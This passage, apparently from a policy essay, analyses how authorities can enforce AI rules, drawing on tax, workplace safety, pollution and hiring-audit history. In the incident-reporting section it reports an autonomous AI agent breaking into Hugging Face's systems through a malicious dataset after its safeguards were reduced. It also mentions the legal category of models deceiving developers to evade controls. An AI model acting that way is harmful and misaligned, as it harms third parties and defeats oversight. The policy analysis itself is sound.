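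Some firms will also stay silent about offences that suit the scheme. Kaplow and Shavell mention firms that underestimate their chance of being caught and firms that do not know they are breaking the law, such as one using a chemical without realising it is regulated. Others know they are unusually hard to catch. If a deployer has so few logs that an inspector would notice its violation only one time in ten, its expected penalty is €800, and it will not pay €3,900 to confess.

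### What makes a report true

The best evidence on when people report honestly comes from tax. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Half, chosen at random, were thoroughly audited, and the rest were not audited. Evasion was close to zero for income that somebody else also reported to the tax authority, as employers do with wages, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported.

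The following year the researchers sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection of taxpayers in both groups. The letters and the earlier audits changed how much people declared of the income that only they reported. Neither affected income that others also reported, because there was almost no evasion to deter. This suggests that the Danes paid tax on their wages largely because they couldn't hide them.

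An AI authority can look for similar second records. A job board knows roughly how many applications it forwarded to the supermarket chain, so the chain would find it hard to leave a third of them out of the log it sends the authority. The company that sold the ranking software knows the chain is a customer. But nobody outside the chain has a record of whether a competent person really looked at the rankings, so a statement that someone did is as hard to check as income that only the taxpayer reports. The second record must also come from someone who doesn't gain from a false report. The surgeons who certified children's ages for Victorian mills kept records too, but many depended on the mill owners for work.

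Many firms do not report. Most American workplaces, for example, failed to send OSHA their yearly injury summaries. OSHA easily reduced part of this problem. According to GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, OSHA tripled the number of reminder postcards it sent and set up a national programme to identify employers that had not filed. It issued 369 citations for failure to file in 2022, up from 95 in 2019, and more establishments now send in their reports.

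Employers also fail to report serious accidents. Since 2015, American employers have had to tell OSHA about a death at work within eight hours and about an amputation, a hospital admission or the loss of an eye within 24. They reported 4,185 deaths and 23,282 severe injuries by April 2017, according to OSHA Law Blog's *OIG to OSHA Improve Guidance for Fatality and Severe Injury Reporting* (2018). David Michaels, who ran OSHA when the rule began, estimated that employers had failed to report at least half of the cases they should have. Biased rankings are much harder to notice than amputations and leave nothing like a hospital record, so an AI authority should expect to hear about a much smaller share of cases.

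The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried something close to Kaplow and Shavell's scheme. Under its Audit Policy, it reduces or waives punitive fines for firms that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that had not. They matched the two groups on industry and on recent history of inspections, violations and enforcement. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than the comparison group, and regulators inspected them 17% less often.

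The benefit seems to have been limited to firms that were already behaving well. Among facilities with no recent violations, those that disclosed a violation had 23% fewer releases afterwards. Among facilities with worse records, the fall was 7%, which could easily be chance, and regulators did not inspect them any less. The facilities also reported the releases themselves, so a plant that got better at hiding leaks would appear to have improved. But a plant that has just begun to audit itself is likely to notice more leaks, which would make the true improvement larger than the measured one.

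In *Big field, small potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that firms disclosed under the Audit Policy with those that ordinary enforcement uncovered, and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was fairly minor. One would expect this if firms mostly disclose violations that are cheap to fix.

An AI authority could still use disclosures when deciding whom to inspect. A deployer with a clean record that reports a small breach is probably safe to leave alone for a while. But a new authority has no records, so at first it can't tell a careful firm from one that reports missing paperwork to distract from something worse. The authority must also keep inspecting. Toffel and Short cite earlier work, some of it their own, in which facilities were more likely to disclose violations after regulators had inspected or penalised them, although the evidence is mixed.

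### New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first place to make employers publish audits of their hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates and "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. An employer that uses such software must have it independently audited every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about its use.

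The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If software selects 10% of men and 8% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

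In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested how much of this information a job seeker could find. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each and found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The rates were only slightly higher among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, of which 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

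The study could not show that any of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit was breaking the law. The law applies only if the software's output replaces human judgement, outweighs every other criterion or overrules a human conclusion. Two employers can therefore use the same product and only one may have to publish an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, may have decided that the law does not cover it, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. An outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

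Employers also had a good reason not to publish. A low ratio is not illegal under the city's law, but a rejected candidate could use it in a federal discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day. The published audits looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all published audits and had found 44 reports by November 2024, in a city with hundreds of thousands of employers.

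New York City relied on complaints to enforce its AI hiring law, and this worked badly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department in charge. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

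If all 17 were real violations, the department's detection rate was about 6%, even though the evidence was on a public website. Its officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. A detection rate that low weakens deterrence as much as a shortage of inspectors does. If the example authority's inspectors noticed 6% of violations instead of 50%, the penalty needed to deter a deployer that saves €40,000 a year would rise from €4 million to about €33 million. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better training and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

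The city has a similar problem with its own software. A later state audit criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. That may mean agencies are reporting more honestly, using more AI, or both.

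The simplest repair would be to make every employer above a certain size file a short statement each year, even if it only says "we use no software to rank or reject candidates". Failing to file would then be a violation however the employer interpreted the law's scope, and a computer could detect it. The city could look for false statements by checking them against the software companies' customer lists. Large employers that use no such software would have to fill in a pointless form, but it would take them a few minutes.

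### Reporting AI incidents

The laws on advanced AI models also depend on companies' own reports, mainly of serious incidents. In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice that most of the large providers have signed sets deadlines for these reports. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU's rules with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as they stood in January 2026.

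| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Providers of the most capable models, to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (once those rules apply) | Providers, to the market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
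| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 mostly covers events that kill or injure someone, or catastrophes on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. An incident without such harm counts only if a model deceived its developer to get round its controls. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under the EU Act, a serious incident also includes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider could therefore have to report that its recruitment software discriminates against women, but only if it finds out about the discrimination.

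Both American laws also require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that neither law requires companies to hand over the test data behind these summaries or provides for an independent check. They are particularly worried about internal models because customers, journalists and rival companies never see them, so a regulator knows only what the developer chooses to tell it.

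The best-known incident so far involved an internal model. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent got in through a malicious data set and carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know whose model it was. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agent was a combination of its own models, including an unreleased one, and that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for a test (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). A European lawmaker said that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post.

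At that time the AI Office could not yet impose fines, but providers' duties had applied for almost a year. The code of practice gives providers five days to report a serious cyberattack, counted from when they become aware that their model was involved. An outsider would struggle to enforce this deadline because only the provider knows when it became aware. SB 53 probably did not require a report, since nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

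OpenAI's admission was valuable in a way that Kaplow and Shavell describe. When a regulator knows that an offence has taken place and is looking for the culprit, one confession ends the search and saves its whole cost. But for the example authority, one deployer's confession reveals nothing about the other 49,999. Regulators should therefore offer the largest discounts to a company that owns up early to an incident that others have noticed but can't explain.

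The case also resembles that of the Danish wage earners, because there was a second record. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account based on more than 17,000 events it had reconstructed from its own logs. OpenAI had by then released seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), though it published a fuller report later. With the victim's account already public, OpenAI would have found it difficult to play the breach down. If the same models had broken only into OpenAI's own systems, there would have been no second record, and perhaps no public report. All these laws could sensibly let victims file incident reports too, even when they do not know whose model attacked them, so that the regulator can compare the two accounts.

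### Paying insiders to report

Employees can sometimes provide a second record from inside the firm. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that an employee of an offending deployer reports it with enough evidence to prove the violation. The yearly chance of a penalty then rises from 1% to about 6%, and the penalty needed to deter a firm that saves €40,000 by breaking the rules falls from €4 million to about €670,000. The example authority would need about 240 inspectors to match this with visits alone.

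The United States pays some people who report wrongdoing by firms. The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, lets a private person sue a firm that has cheated the federal government and keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. In the year to September 2024, whistleblowers filed 979 such suits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, pays 10% to 30% of what it collects if a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

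There is fairly good evidence that rewards encourage people to report wrongdoing. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the government is often the victim and rewards are therefore available under the False Claims Act, but only 14% of the cases in other industries. The gap may have other causes, such as more health care staff having professional duties to patients. But it is large, and many of the employees who exposed a fraud lost their jobs or had to move to another industry, which makes it plausible that money matters.

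Rewards also attract people with little to report. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than half of them. An authority that can carry out 1,000 inspections a year needs a quick way to discard most tips, or sorting them will take up the time its inspectors need to act on the good ones.

The main problem with rewarding people who report AI deployers would be that the fines are small. A firm with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000 for breaching a deployer's duties, so a reward of 20% of the fine could not exceed €60,000 and would realistically be much less. A recruiter who expects to lose her job for reporting her employer would be unwise to do it for that amount. If a provider were fined €15 million, a 20% reward would be €3 million. Rewards therefore make more sense for reporting the companies that build AI than the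 thousands that use it.

The EU offers whistleblowers protection and anonymity but does not pay them. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online channel where people can report violations of the AI Act anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Since August 2026 EU law has also protected people who report violations from dismissal and other retaliation by their employers. This protection does little for an engineer in San Francisco, where an employer's decisions fall mostly under American law. SB 53 protects employees whose work includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in the RAISE Act.

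### Complaints, lawsuits and harms nobody notices

Most regulators rely heavily on complaints, partly because they cost nothing to collect and ignoring them looks bad. In *Why Complain?* (2005), David Weil and Amanda Pyles compared complaints by American workers with measures of how often employers in each industry broke wage and safety laws. They estimated about 130 overtime violations for every complaint. Some industries with very poor compliance produced few complaints, because their workers did not know their rights, had no union, or feared losing their jobs.

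An agency that follows complaints will therefore tend to visit workplaces where people feel safe enough to complain, and may miss industries that produce no complaints but need inspectors more. Complaints are still useful, especially for urgent dangers that an inspector can confirm in an hour.

Victims of AI violations also often can't know that anything has happened to them. Suppose the supermarket chain's software puts forward 10% of men and 8% of women. It then rejects 90 of every 100 men and 92 of every 100 women. A rejected woman can't tell whether she is one of the extra two, even if she compares notes with twenty friends. By contrast, a worker whose employer hasn't paid her overtime can at least see from her payslip that it is missing.

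EU law gives little help to a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that such an applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired somebody else, or on what criteria, although a court may count a complete refusal to give information against the employer. Besides requiring notice to applicants, the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them. But an explanation of one person's ranking will not show that the software favours men, because that pattern is visible only in the figures for all applicants.

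The people who could check those figures have reasons not to. The chain's recruiters read only the top tenth of applications, so they never see whom the software rejected. Its personnel director could ask for a count by sex, but a bad result would be evidence against the company. The supplier may see the same pattern at several customers, but would lose sales by announcing it.

Outsiders have so far spotted many of the problems with AI systems. Raji and colleagues credit academics, journalists and campaign groups with some of the most important findings of algorithmic bias. In one of their examples, the American government tested facial recognition for years without measuring how accuracy differed between ethnic groups. Outside researchers then published the Gender Shades study of commercial face-analysis software. The government later measured these differences and found that some systems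 were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

Outsiders can test recruitment software by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex. This takes far fewer applications than comparing real candidates. If the software never preferred the woman's copy, about 400 pairs would give an 80% chance of confirming a gap between selection rates of 10% for men and 8% for women, compared with 3,200 real applicants of each sex. An employer would notice 800 fake applications for one job, so testers would have to spread them over many employers that use the same product. An authority could commission such tests itself, with the supplier's cooperation if necessary.

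Private lawsuits can uncover evidence that complaints can't, because a judge can order a company to hand over its data. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty, applied for more than a hundred jobs through software made by Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. In May 2025 a federal judge in California gave preliminary approval for his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty nationwide.

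Mobley's case shows that a victim has to be in an unusual position to notice the harm. He had a hundred rejections to compare and a timestamp that revealed that software was involved. Someone who applied for three jobs would have had no such evidence to show a lawyer.

People sue more often when the law sets a fixed payment for each violation, because they do not have to prove how much they lost. An Illinois law on biometric data, such as face scans, entitles people to between $1,000 and $5,000 per violation, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action under it. Such lawsuits can produce far more enforcement than any state agency could afford. But the fixed payments also encourage lawyers to pursue rich companies for technical breaches and ignore worse conduct by poor ones. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, gives job seekers no right to sue.

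European applicants have to rely mainly on equality law. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software put on the market from 9 December 2026, provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination. The Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Under equality law, once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate, but rejected applicants lack those facts. National equality bodies may be able to find them, because the AI Act gives authorities that protect fundamental rights access to the documentation of high-risk systems. If the documentation is not enough, the equality bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the software.

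## Cooperation between regulators and the firms they regulate

Punishing every firm that breaks the rules would overwhelm a small staff. The example authority's 40 inspectors work a total of about 8,800 days a year. Suppose their 1,000 inspections uncover 200 violators, and a contested fine takes 60 days of staff time for evidence, hearings and an appeal. Fining all 200 would take 12,000 days, more than the inspectors work in a year. If the authority instead fines ten firms, warns the other 190 and spends two days checking on each firm it warned, the total is 980 days, about as long as 110 inspections take.

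Warnings can work because many violations are easy to correct once somebody points them out. An employer whose software deletes its logs after 30 days can probably extend that to six months in an afternoon. Firms that trust the regulator may also volunteer information an inspector wouldn't find in nine days, such as which branches ignore the instructions.

This advantage is smaller with AI, because the firms that use it often do not know its risks. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that a developer may keep a model's weaknesses confidential, and that some faults appear only when several companies' products run together. They write mainly about AI that acts without human approval, but the point also applies to software that ranks job applicants. A supermarket chain that cooperates with the regulator can explain how its recruiters use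 the rankings, but probably not why the software ranks women lower.

### Persuading first and punishing later

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite gave the standard account of this approach in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. The regulator starts with persuasion. If a firm does not respond, the regulator escalates to a formal warning, then a fine, then prosecution, and finally revocation of the firm's licence. It eases off when the firm starts to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. They argued that the penalties at the top are what make persuasion work, since a firm will negotiate seriously with an official who could shut it down.

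The political scientist John Scholz explained in 1984 why both sides might prefer such an arrangement. He treated enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains in any single round by not cooperating, but both do better over time if they cooperate. The regulator can be flexible or enforce every rule to the letter, and the firm can comply in good faith or evade. In Scholz's strategy, the regulator is flexible while the firm complies, becomes strict if the firm evades, and is flexible again if the firm returns to compliance.

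Suppose complying costs a deployer €40,000 a year while the authority is flexible. If the authority turns strict, fines, disputes and paperwork raise the deployer's costs to €90,000 a year. A deployer that evades the rules saves €40,000 now but risks paying an extra €50,000 every year after the authority notices. If the authority then stays strict permanently, and the deployer discounts each year's costs to 90% of the previous year's, the extra costs add up to €450,000. Evasion therefore pays unless the authority has at least a 9% chance of noticing it each year (40,000 ÷ 450,000), and the example authority has only a 1% chance. If the authority forgave firms, as Scholz recommended, the threat would be smaller, so deterring evasion would require an even higher chance of noticing it.

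Scholz's argument thus suits a regulator that deals with the same firms constantly, as the AI Office does with the large model providers. It is less suited to deployers that see an inspector once in 50 years, because such rare contact is hardly a repeated game.

Starting with persuasion also weakens deterrence before the first visit, because if every first offender gets only a warning, a firm can break the rules without risk until an inspector arrives. An authority with few inspectors therefore has to fine some first offenders, especially those who must have known they were breaking the rules. After a warning, the authority is in a much stronger position, because it knows which firm to watch and what to look for, and can go back within months. Leonard Horner's warnings to mill owners worked for this reason.

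### The alkali inspectors

Britain's alkali inspectors relied heavily on persuasion from 1864, and it worked well for one pollutant, hydrogen chloride. Alkali works released this acid gas when they made soda from salt, and it killed trees and crops for miles around. By the 1850s they were releasing about 115,000 tons a year, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate*. The Alkali Act of 1863 required every works to condense 95% of the gas. In 1836 a manufacturer, William Gossage, had invented a tower that could do this. *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890* (Hawes, 1995) recounts that manufacturers had agreed to the 95% limit before Parliament considered it.

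Robert Angus Smith, the chief inspector, had four assistants for the whole country. Few works employed a qualified chemist, so the inspectors ended up advising owners on how to run their plant. They still checked emissions themselves. One of the assistants, Alfred Fletcher, designed a device that sampled the gas in a flue over several days, and the inspectors sealed it to prevent tampering. A works could no longer pass by complying only during an inspector's visit.

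Smith hated going to court. In 1876 he reported only four prosecutions to a royal commission, which appalled his civil service colleagues, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *Robert Angus Smith and the pressure for wider and tighter pollution regulation*. But the first two came early, both against firms in the Lancashire town of St Helens, and Hawes suggests that Smith may have wanted to demonstrate his new authority.

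Manufacturers also had to worry about lawsuits. In January 1863 a county court awarded a farmer damages against a copper smelter, and the judge said that a victim could recover his whole loss from any one of the firms polluting his land. Higher courts later rejected this view, but while Parliament was debating the Alkali Act, a manufacturer could reasonably prefer a fixed limit on emissions to repeated lawsuits.

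According to Scientific American's *Alkali Manufactories*, less than 2% of the acid gas escaped in 1888, against a legal maximum of 5%, and inspectors took only two of the 1,057 works they visited to court over emissions. But by then manufacturers could turn the acid into bleaching powder. Those who used the older process sold soda at a loss and made their money from chlorine products, so they would have wanted to catch the gas even without an inspector.

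The inspectors did much worse with hydrogen sulphide, which smells of rotten eggs. At St Helens, manufacturers poured much of the acid they condensed into the local brook, where it mixed with drainage from their waste heaps. People could smell the gas up to eight miles away. The remedy was to recover the sulphur from the waste, which was expensive and technically uncertain. In 1877 manufacturers promised to stop draining acid into the brook, but by 1880 they were draining as much as before. In 1882 Smith told them that recovering the sulphur was urgent, but got no satisfactory reply. An Act of 1881 had made it an offence to let the two wastes mix, but the heaps were decades old and inspectors could seldom prove whose drainage was to blame. In 1890 only two manufacturers in the town were recovering sulphur.

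So persuasion worked when the inspectors could measure the gas at each works and the firms could afford the remedy. It failed with the same firms and inspectors when neither was true.

Smith's successors prosecuted even less. The minister Eldon Griffiths told Parliament that the inspectorate had brought nine prosecutions in the 25 years to 1971, according to Hansard (1972), the official record of debates. It covered about 2,100 premises around that time, according to Hansard's *Alkali inspectorate*. At that rate, the average site would be prosecuted about once in 5,800 years. In Hansard (1971), Griffiths pointed out that yearly emissions of cement dust had fallen from over 100,000 tons in 1958 to about 36,000 in 1970, although industry had grown. But he refused to make the inspectorate publish its data, arguing that it worked well with industry voluntarily. Outsiders therefore had no good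 way to judge whether a tougher inspectorate would have achieved more.

### The Robens reforms

British workplace safety regulation moved further towards cooperation in the 1970s. Around 1,000 people a year were dying because of their work. Nine Acts and more than 500 sets of regulations governed safety, yet about 8 million workers had no legal protection. The government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, who had run the nationalised coal industry. In its 1972 report, the committee blamed accidents mainly on apathy. It argued that too many detailed rules made apathy worse because employers and workers came to see safety as the government's job.

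Sirrs shows in *Accidents and Apathy* that this conclusion suited the factory inspectors, who had long preferred advice to prosecution. Their chief, John Plumbe, had warned in 1970 that if inspectors rigidly enforced everything they could take to court, firms would stop asking them for advice and standards would suffer.

The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set general goals and left employers to work out how to meet them. Codes of practice took the place of many detailed rules, and employers and unions got seats on the commission that developed the standards. The Act also gave inspectors stronger powers. They could order a firm to correct a hazard, or stop dangerous work immediately, without going to court first, and ignoring such an order was a crime. An inspector could therefore escalate in a single visit, which the Victorian inspectors could not do after 1844.

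Deaths among employees fell by more than four fifths over the next four decades. However, many mines and heavy industries closed during those years, and factory deaths had been falling since the start of the century, so it is hard to say how much the Act contributed.

Patrick Kinnersly, an early critic, called the idea that employers and workers naturally share an interest in preventing accidents "a dangerous myth". Steve Tombs and David Whyte later argued that self-regulation collapses if budget cuts stop the regulator from enforcing the law. Their objection is the more worrying for AI, because there are already few enforcers and duties such as competent human oversight are goals of the kind Robens favoured.

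### Maine 200

In 1990 workplaces in Maine had an injury and illness rate 63% above the American average. In 1993 OSHA's local office told the 200 employers with the most compensation claims that they could either find and correct their own hazards under a safety plan or expect a thorough inspection. Nearly all chose the plan. Together they had about 1,300 workplaces, far more than OSHA's staff in Maine could have visited.

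OSHA reported that within two years these employers had identified more than fourteen times as many hazards as its inspectors could have cited, and that nearly six in ten had reduced their injury rates. Government Executive's *Court shoots down OSHA reform program* (1999) reported a 70% fall in serious injuries.

This is weak evidence that the programme worked. Injuries usually fall after a bad year, so more than half of these employers would probably have improved without the programme. Maine also tightened its compensation law in 1993, which could have reduced claims without making anyone safer. OSHA did not choose the employers at random, so there was no proper comparison group. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health*, a 2004 review of OSHA's voluntary programmes in general, found promising signs but too little data to show how effective each one was.

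OSHA nevertheless took the idea nationwide in 1997 as the Cooperative Compliance Program. Workplaces that joined would cut their chance of an inspection by 70% to 90%. Nearly 87% of the roughly 12,000 employers OSHA invited had signed up by March 1998, according to Relias Media's *OSHA program finally dies in federal court*. Business groups sued, and an official of the National Association of Manufacturers complained of coercion, as EHS Today's *Court Rules Against OSHA's CCP* reported.

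In April 1999 a federal appeals court struck the programme down because OSHA had introduced it without the advance notice and chance to comment that the law requires for new rules (the Federalist Society's *D.C. Circuit Vacates OSHA Directive* (1999) welcomed the decision). The court noted that the safety plans had to go beyond the law in some respects (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). OSHA had called the programme voluntary, but the threat of inspection that persuaded firms to join also made it look like a rule. That year OSHA switched to the inspection lottery that later gave researchers much better evidence than Maine had.

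An AI authority could copy Maine's offer and avoid the legal problem by asking only for what the law already requires, but it would need to limit the number of letters. Suppose the example authority wrote to 2,000 deployers, and 300 refused or did not reply. Half of its yearly capacity would be enough to inspect all 300 and check 200 of those that accepted. If it wrote to all 50,000 and only a tenth refused, it would have 5,000 firms to inspect, which is more than it could manage, and the firms would soon realise this.

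### Capture and hidden inaction

Inspectors who cooperate with firms spend a lot of time with them and may come to see safety as the firms do. This is one route to regulatory capture. Tucker (1988), in *Making The Workplace 'Safe' in Capitalism*, describes something close to it in the Canadian province of Ontario, which appointed its first three factory inspectors in 1887. The three included James Brown, a mechanic and active trade unionist, and Robert Barber, a manufacturer.

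From 1888 to 1900 the inspectors brought 35 charges, 31 of them by Brown. They recorded 207 deaths and 2,632 serious injuries in those years, and none led to a charge over unsafe conditions. The courts were not the obstacle, since 20 of the 35 charges ended in a conviction and only three in an outright acquittal. Barber believed that careless workers caused most accidents and that most employers meant well. In 1891 he reported that employers were ready to comply "so long as no great outlay of money is involved".

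When a trades council in Brantford complained in June 1898 that several factories had no ventilation fans, Barber told the minister that the union wanted to annoy a company that did not recognise it. The minister ordered him to act in March 1900, 21 months after the complaint. Meanwhile, Barber's annual reports described cordial visits and employers who were willing to improve, but often left unclear whether those employers had done anything. Tucker concludes that most inspectors had come to define compliance as whatever cost employers little.

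Defenders of persuasion reply that it was the best use of inspectors' scarce time, as historians have argued about the British inspectors. By 1901 Ontario had four inspectors for 6,543 factories. Tucker answers that the government chose to employ so few, and that Brown prosecuted under the same constraints. This seems a good answer, although the injury records are too crude for Tucker to show that workers were any safer in Brown's district. He also notes that Scholz and Braithwaite both recommended a mix of tactics, including prosecution for firms that cheat. Ontario is therefore strong evidence against persuasion without the threat of prosecution, but much weaker evidence against responsive regulation.

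To prevent capture, Ayres and Braithwaite would give a third party, such as a union or a consumer group, access to the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations and the right to take firms to court itself. As a simpler safeguard, the authority could publish each warning with the date by which the firm promised to comply, and later report whether it did. Such a list would have exposed the 21 months of inaction in the Barber case.

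Cooperation can also favour large firms. A supermarket chain has lawyers who can meet an inspector, propose a plan and document its progress. A firm of twelve people may not answer the first letter, and the inspector may mistake its silence for defiance. Large firms also have more say in the standards, and some will support rules that hurt smaller rivals, as some mill owners did in 1833. An authority can reduce this unfairness by offering small firms free advice and judging every firm by whether it fixed the violation rather than how it handled the correspondence.

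### Cooperation with AI companies

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closest to responsive regulation. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties behind the code apply to every provider. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether they follow it. Providers that do not sign, such as Meta, have to demonstrate compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

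The AI Office's powers form a pyramid much like Ayres and Braithwaite's. The Office can begin with an informal dialogue, and if a provider makes promises there, the Commission can make them legally binding. Document requests, model tests and fines come next, and removal from the market is at the top.

The law therefore backs the code with a credible threat, but in practice the threat depends on whether some 40 people in the safety unit notice a broken promise. They also have no equivalent of the alkali inspectors' 95% limit. The safety chapter largely leaves each company to define and justify the level of risk it considers acceptable, so a company could keep its promises by setting that level high.

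Voluntary testing agreements carry a much weaker threat of penalties. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to their new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models on a similar basis. In 2025 the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The company needed no threat because it wanted to know about the flaws and could correct them easily.

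But the agreements gave neither institute the power to demand a model, delay its release or fine a company that withdrew. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, several companies promised to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet given the British institute such access. Companies gain free expertise and a better reputation from these tests, and may hope to avoid stricter laws. Those benefits might not be enough to keep a company cooperating if the testers were about to find a fault that would delay a profitable product for months. A company might stop cooperating for the same reason with outside evaluators it had invited to work on its premises.

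A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a new AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The AI Act requires every member state to set one up or join another state's. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, though it must still compensate anyone it harms. Companies that join still face a real threat, because the authority can stop a test that poses a serious risk, and a company that departs from the plan loses its protection from fines.

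A sandbox puts no pressure on companies that stay out, which probably include the worst offenders, and it takes a lot of staff time. If the example authority accepted 20 projects a year and spent 30 days on each, it would give up nearly 70 inspections. A new authority might still find that worthwhile for a few years, because its staff would learn how these systems work from the people who build them.

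## Private auditors and insurers as inspectors

A sandbox takes up the regulator's own staff, whereas private auditors are additional staff paid by someone else. If the law required each of the example authority's 50,000 deployers to have an audit every five years, auditors would carry out 10,000 audits a year, ten times the authority's own inspections. At nearly nine days each, these audits would require about 400 auditors. If an audit cost €5,000, each deployer would pay an average of €1,000 a year, and taxpayers would pay almost nothing.

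The firm usually chooses and pays its own auditor, which can weaken the audit. An auditor who reports a violation may lose the next contract to a more lenient rival, and a thorough auditor has to charge more than a careless one. Mill owners exploited this weakness when they picked the surgeons who certified children's ages. Company accounts, credit ratings and many food labels still depend on auditors hired by the firms they audit.

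### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on how to correct this comes from a second experiment in Gujarat, by the researchers who studied extra inspections there. A court order had required the more polluting plants since 1996 to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

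Everyone involved nevertheless thought the reports were worthless. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors charged so little that they can't have taken the measurements at all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with the regulator's help. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants and changed the auditing rules for them in four ways:

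- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

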